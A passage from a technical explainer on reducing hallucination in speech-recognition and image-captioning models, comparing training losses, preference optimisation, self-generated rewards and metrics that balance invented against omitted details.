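The experiment also can't show that the stock phrases themselves made the difference. Zolkepli did not test adding the same number of ordinary spoken sentences in the same languages, which would also have reduced the share of blanks and refreshed the model's training in those languages. The test phrases also use the same synthetic voices as the training phrases, so part of the gain in recovery may come from training on those voices.

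A developer who chose the training set with the lower final loss would pick the wrong one. In the runs that trained small add-on weights, the median loss was 0.32 without the spoken phrases and 0.62 with them. Blank transcripts are easy to predict, so a set with more of them has a lower loss however the model handles speech.

The choice of which weights to train also mattered. Each layer of Whisper has attention heads and feed-forward parts, which process each position separately. When the data included the spoken phrases, adapting both gave less text over non-speech than adapting attention alone in all 15 comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. Without the phrases, adapting the feed-forward parts as well made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, suppressed most text over city noise by training only a few attention heads. They changed those heads directly, whereas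 Zolkepli trained small additions to the weights. The two studies also used different noises, so their results may not conflict.

### Losses that compare inputs and texts

Zolkepli's added clips make the model distinguish two inputs that could go with the same text. Some training objectives make this comparison explicitly. The contrastive loss behind CLIP gives an image a higher similarity to its own text than to the other texts in the batch. An image–text matching loss trains a classifier instead. If m(x, y) is the classifier's probability that text y belongs to image x, and y′ is a text from another image, the loss is:

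loss = −log m(x, y) − log(1 − m(x, y′))

Developers often use a hard negative, a y′ that resembles the right text, so that the classifier can't succeed by checking only the general subject.

The contrastive loss teaches a model little about fine detail, though both losses would seem to discourage it from ignoring its input. Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, give two reasons. First, if a caption mentions a red couch, a lamp and a dog, those words are usually enough to pick out the right picture from a batch, so the model doesn't need to learn which thing is red. Second, the model compresses the whole picture into one vector, which can lose the link between a colour and its object. They cite a test in which CLIP matched a picture of an eggplant and a lemon to "a purple lemon" rather than "a yellow lemon".

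Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026), in *Auto-Comp*, found this kind of confusion in all 20 matching models they tested. They generated pictures of objects with known colours and positions, then gave each model the correct caption and versions with the colours or positions swapped. Accuracy fell as the number of objects grew. Captions that repeated an object or a colour also misled the models. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that such models also often fail to distinguish a statement from its denial, and cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of training captions contain a negation.

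Training on captions with swapped or replaced words helps a model with the kinds of error those captions contain. Pham and colleagues note that the gains often don't carry over to slightly different errors, and that the model can get worse at other tasks. They instead train the model to match each image with short phrases from its caption, such as "a red couch". This gave the best results on two standard tests of telling correct captions from ones with such errors, but accuracy on ImageNet dropped modestly.

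### Why a matching loss does not ground the text

Even a perfect matching loss would not by itself ground a captioner's output in the image. The matching loss trains a score for a finished text, but a captioner generates each word from its own probabilities, which log loss still pushes towards the proportions in the data. The matching loss can help only indirectly, by improving the image vectors that the captioner takes as input.

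In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this by giving the same captioner extra training with different losses on CC3M, the collection of cleaned alt text. They then fine-tuned every version on MSCOCO's human captions and counted the captions that named an object not in the picture. The last column is for pictures of objects that MSCOCO's captions don't cover.

| Loss in the extra training | MSCOCO pictures | Unfamiliar objects |
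|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 11.6% | 33.5% |
| Contrastive | 11.7% | 33.8% |
| Contrastive, comparing single words with parts of the image | 11.3% | 32.9% |
| The same, plus matching with hard negatives | 11.7% | 33.3% |
| Log loss on the captions | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Log loss, plus filling in hidden object names | 9.0% | 13.1% |

The contrastive and matching losses made almost no difference. The captioner's image encoder came from CLIP, which had already trained on 400 million pairs with a contrastive loss, so training on another three million may have improved it little. The result therefore doesn't show that the losses are useless.

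Training on the alt text with ordinary log loss more than halved the errors on unfamiliar objects. The alt text contains mismatched pairs, but it also shows the model many more kinds of object, and here that seems to have mattered more. Removing all the object names from a caption and training the model to restore them, with the picture available, helped further. Hiding a random 15% of the words hardly helped, probably because the model can guess "fork" without looking at the picture if "broccoli" stays in the caption. When both are removed, the picture is the main clue.

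Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, put the comparison inside the model that writes. They used an image generator to remove or replace some of the objects in each training picture. The model π then learns to give the original text y more probability with the real picture x⁺ than with the edited one x⁻, relative to a frozen copy π₀:

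loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y | x⁺) / π₀(y | x⁺)) − log(π(y | x⁻) / π₀(y | x⁻))])

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO) with two pictures and one text, instead of one picture and two texts. If the model makes the text equally more likely for every picture, both terms rise by the same amount and the loss doesn't change. The model therefore can't lower the loss by strengthening its language prior, but it can do so by attending to the changed objects.

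Wu and colleagues combined this loss with similar ones for the user's instruction and the model's answer. The full combination reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 52.3% to 7.2%. Without the picture loss, the share was 10.8%. Edited pictures worked better than random ones, which a model can reject by their general subject. The method also lowered LLaVA's score on a broad test of perception by 7%, slightly less than the 9% drop with ordinary DPO.

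### A reward from the model's own checks

Preference training needs a way to decide which of two texts is better. The CIDEr score is a poor choice, because training models to raise it increased hallucination in Rohrbach and colleagues' tests. Dai and colleagues found the same for unfamiliar objects.

Chen and colleagues use the model's own judgement for part of the reward, since LLaVA often denies an object it has just invented when asked about it directly. Their training method, OSCAR, works in five steps:

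1. The model describes a picture one sentence at a time. It samples several candidates for each next sentence, so the possible descriptions branch like a tree.
2. For each candidate, the model answers whether the sentence mentions objects that are not in the picture. The probability it gives to "No" is the first part of the reward.
3. The model then finishes the description from that point. If the result names any object missing from MSCOCO's labels for the picture, the second part of the reward is zero. Otherwise, the model rates the description's logic, fluency and lack of repetition from 0 to 10, and the second part is a tenth of that rating.
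4. A program passes the rewards back up the tree, so a sentence scores badly if it tends to lead to inventions later.
5. The best and worst descriptions become a preference pair, as do sentences on the best path and their worst alternatives. DPO trains the model on 120,000 such pairs, and the updated model then produces new ones for the next round.

Suppose the candidates for a first sentence are "A man sits at a table" and "A man is having dinner". The model gives "No" a probability of 0.95 for the first and 0.90 for the second. The first leads to an accurate description with a rating of 8, so its total is 0.95 + 0.8 = 1.75. The second leads the model to add a wine glass that isn't there, so its total is 0.90. Training will favour the first sentence because it led to fewer mistakes, even though both may be true.

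Chen and colleagues ran three rounds on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. In the table, "absent" is the share of descriptions that name an object that isn't in the image, and "coverage" is the share of objects in the image that the model mentions, measured on a separate collection called AMBER.

| Training | 7B absent | 7B coverage | 13B absent | 13B coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 49.6% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
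| One round | 32.0% | 46.0% | 16.4% | 45.8% |
| Two rounds | 28.6% | 45.4% | 7.8% | 48.7% |
| Three rounds | 27.6% | 45.7% | 5.4% | 47.6% |

Hallucination fell much more than coverage, so the models did not improve just by leaving more out. The smaller model's POPE score rose only from 85.9 to 86.2. That model seems to have become more selective about what it mentions without becoming much better at recognising objects.

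Chen and colleagues call the method "self-calibration", but it also relies on human labels. After one round with the search and the model's own checks but without the second part of the reward, 45.6% of descriptions named an absent object. The figure was 44.0% with the second part but without the model's checks, and 32.0% with both. The second part depends on MSCOCO's labels, which cover the same 80 types of object that the test counts. The improvement carried over to AMBER, where the share of faulty descriptions fell from 31.2% to 17.2%, but a developer without labelled pictures would need some other check.

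Much of the benefit may come from the descriptions rather than from DPO. Ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 of OSCAR's preferred descriptions cut the share of faulty descriptions on AMBER to 15.4%. Fine-tuning on the same number of Qwen3-VL's more detailed descriptions instead doubled the original share to 62.7%.

### Rewards that make a model say less

Rewarding a model for avoiding errors can teach it to say less. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with three common reinforcement learning methods. In each, the model writes several descriptions of a picture, and every word in a description gets credit or blame according to the reward for the whole description. A smaller share of the trained models' statements were false, but the models also made fewer statements. In detailed descriptions, the average number of separate facts fell from 41.6 to 31.7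 with one method (GRPO) and to 24.3 with another (DAPO).

Long and colleagues give two reasons why training can teach a model to leave objects out. First, if a description names five objects correctly and invents a sixth, a low reward for the whole description makes the five correct mentions less likely too. Second, the labels cover only MSCOCO's 80 object types, so a correct mention of anything else gets no reward. Leaving objects out is then the easiest way to avoid a penalty.

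Their alternative gives each clause its own reward and applies it only to the words in that clause:

| What the clause names | Reward |
|---|---|
| Any absent object | −1 |
| No object on the list | −0.1 |
| Only present objects that the description has already named | 0 |
| At least one new present object, and no absent ones | +1 |

If the picture shows no bench, the three clauses in "a woman talks on a phone, sitting on a bench, on a quiet afternoon" would get +1, −1 and −0.1. The phone clause keeps its full reward even though the bench clause is wrong. The small penalty for a clause that names nothing discourages vague filler, which would otherwise be a way to avoid mistakes.

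To make the rewards less sparse, they had a large model label 5,000 pictures for the presence or absence of 160 types of object. People checked 30 random pictures for each type and revised the instructions until a fresh sample contained no errors. An error-free sample of 30 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%.

| Labels used in the test | Absent objects, as a share of those named | Present objects named |
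|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 4.9% → 4.8% | 64.0% → 73.2% |
| MSCOCO's 80 types | 15.1% → 13.4% | 64.3% → 73.7% |
| The 160 types | 11.8% → 9.4% | 50.5% → 69.6% |

The model clearly became more informative, but these figures don't show that it invented less. For every 100 objects present in AMBER's pictures, the original model named 64.0 of them and about 3.3 absent ones, while the trained model named 73.2 and about 3.7. With the 160 types, the number of absent objects rose from about 6.8 to 7.2. The share of errors fell because the model named more objects correctly. In a more open test judged by a language model, the share of answers with a hallucination did fall, from 39.6% to 33.3%.

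### Measuring both inventing and omitting

All these methods have to balance two kinds of mistake. Suppose a model gives a detail a probability p of being right, a false detail costs I, and leaving out a true one costs O. Writing the detail has an expected cost of (1 − p) × I, and leaving it out costs p × O, so the model should write it only if:

p > I / (I + O)

If inventing a detail is as bad as omitting a true one, the threshold for mentioning it is 50%, and a model that gives a dark shape a 70% chance of being a computer mouse should mention the mouse. If an invention is nine times as bad, as it might be in medical notes, the threshold is 90% and the model should leave the mouse out. A higher threshold means fewer inventions and more omissions, even if the model uses its input no better. Better use of the input can reduce both, but a test that counts only inventions can't distinguish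 this improvement from a higher threshold.

For speech recognition, a developer needs to count how often a model writes text when nobody is speaking, and test the same model on speech to see what it leaves out. The speech should include short phrases such as "thank you", which a model trained on blank transcripts is most likely to suppress. Zolkepli's clips of repeated speech test for both mistakes at once, because a model can write too many repeats or none. He also tested 58 languages and found damage that did not show up in the English recordings.

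For captions, Long and colleagues combine the share of named objects that are absent, H, with the share of present objects that the caption names, C:

caption score = 2 × (1 − H) × C / [(1 − H) + C]

A model that names almost nothing gets a low score, even if it makes few mistakes. The original Qwen2.5-VL scored 76.5 on AMBER. GRPO lowered the score to 69.9, while the clause-by-clause reward raised it to 82.8.

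However, the formula gives equal weight to naming absent objects and omitting present ones, which few users would do. The original model scored 76.5, with 4.9% of the objects it named absent and 64.0% of the present ones covered. A model with 36% absent and 95.1% covered would get the same score. Developers should therefore report both rates as well as any combined score, and compare models at similar coverage where they can.
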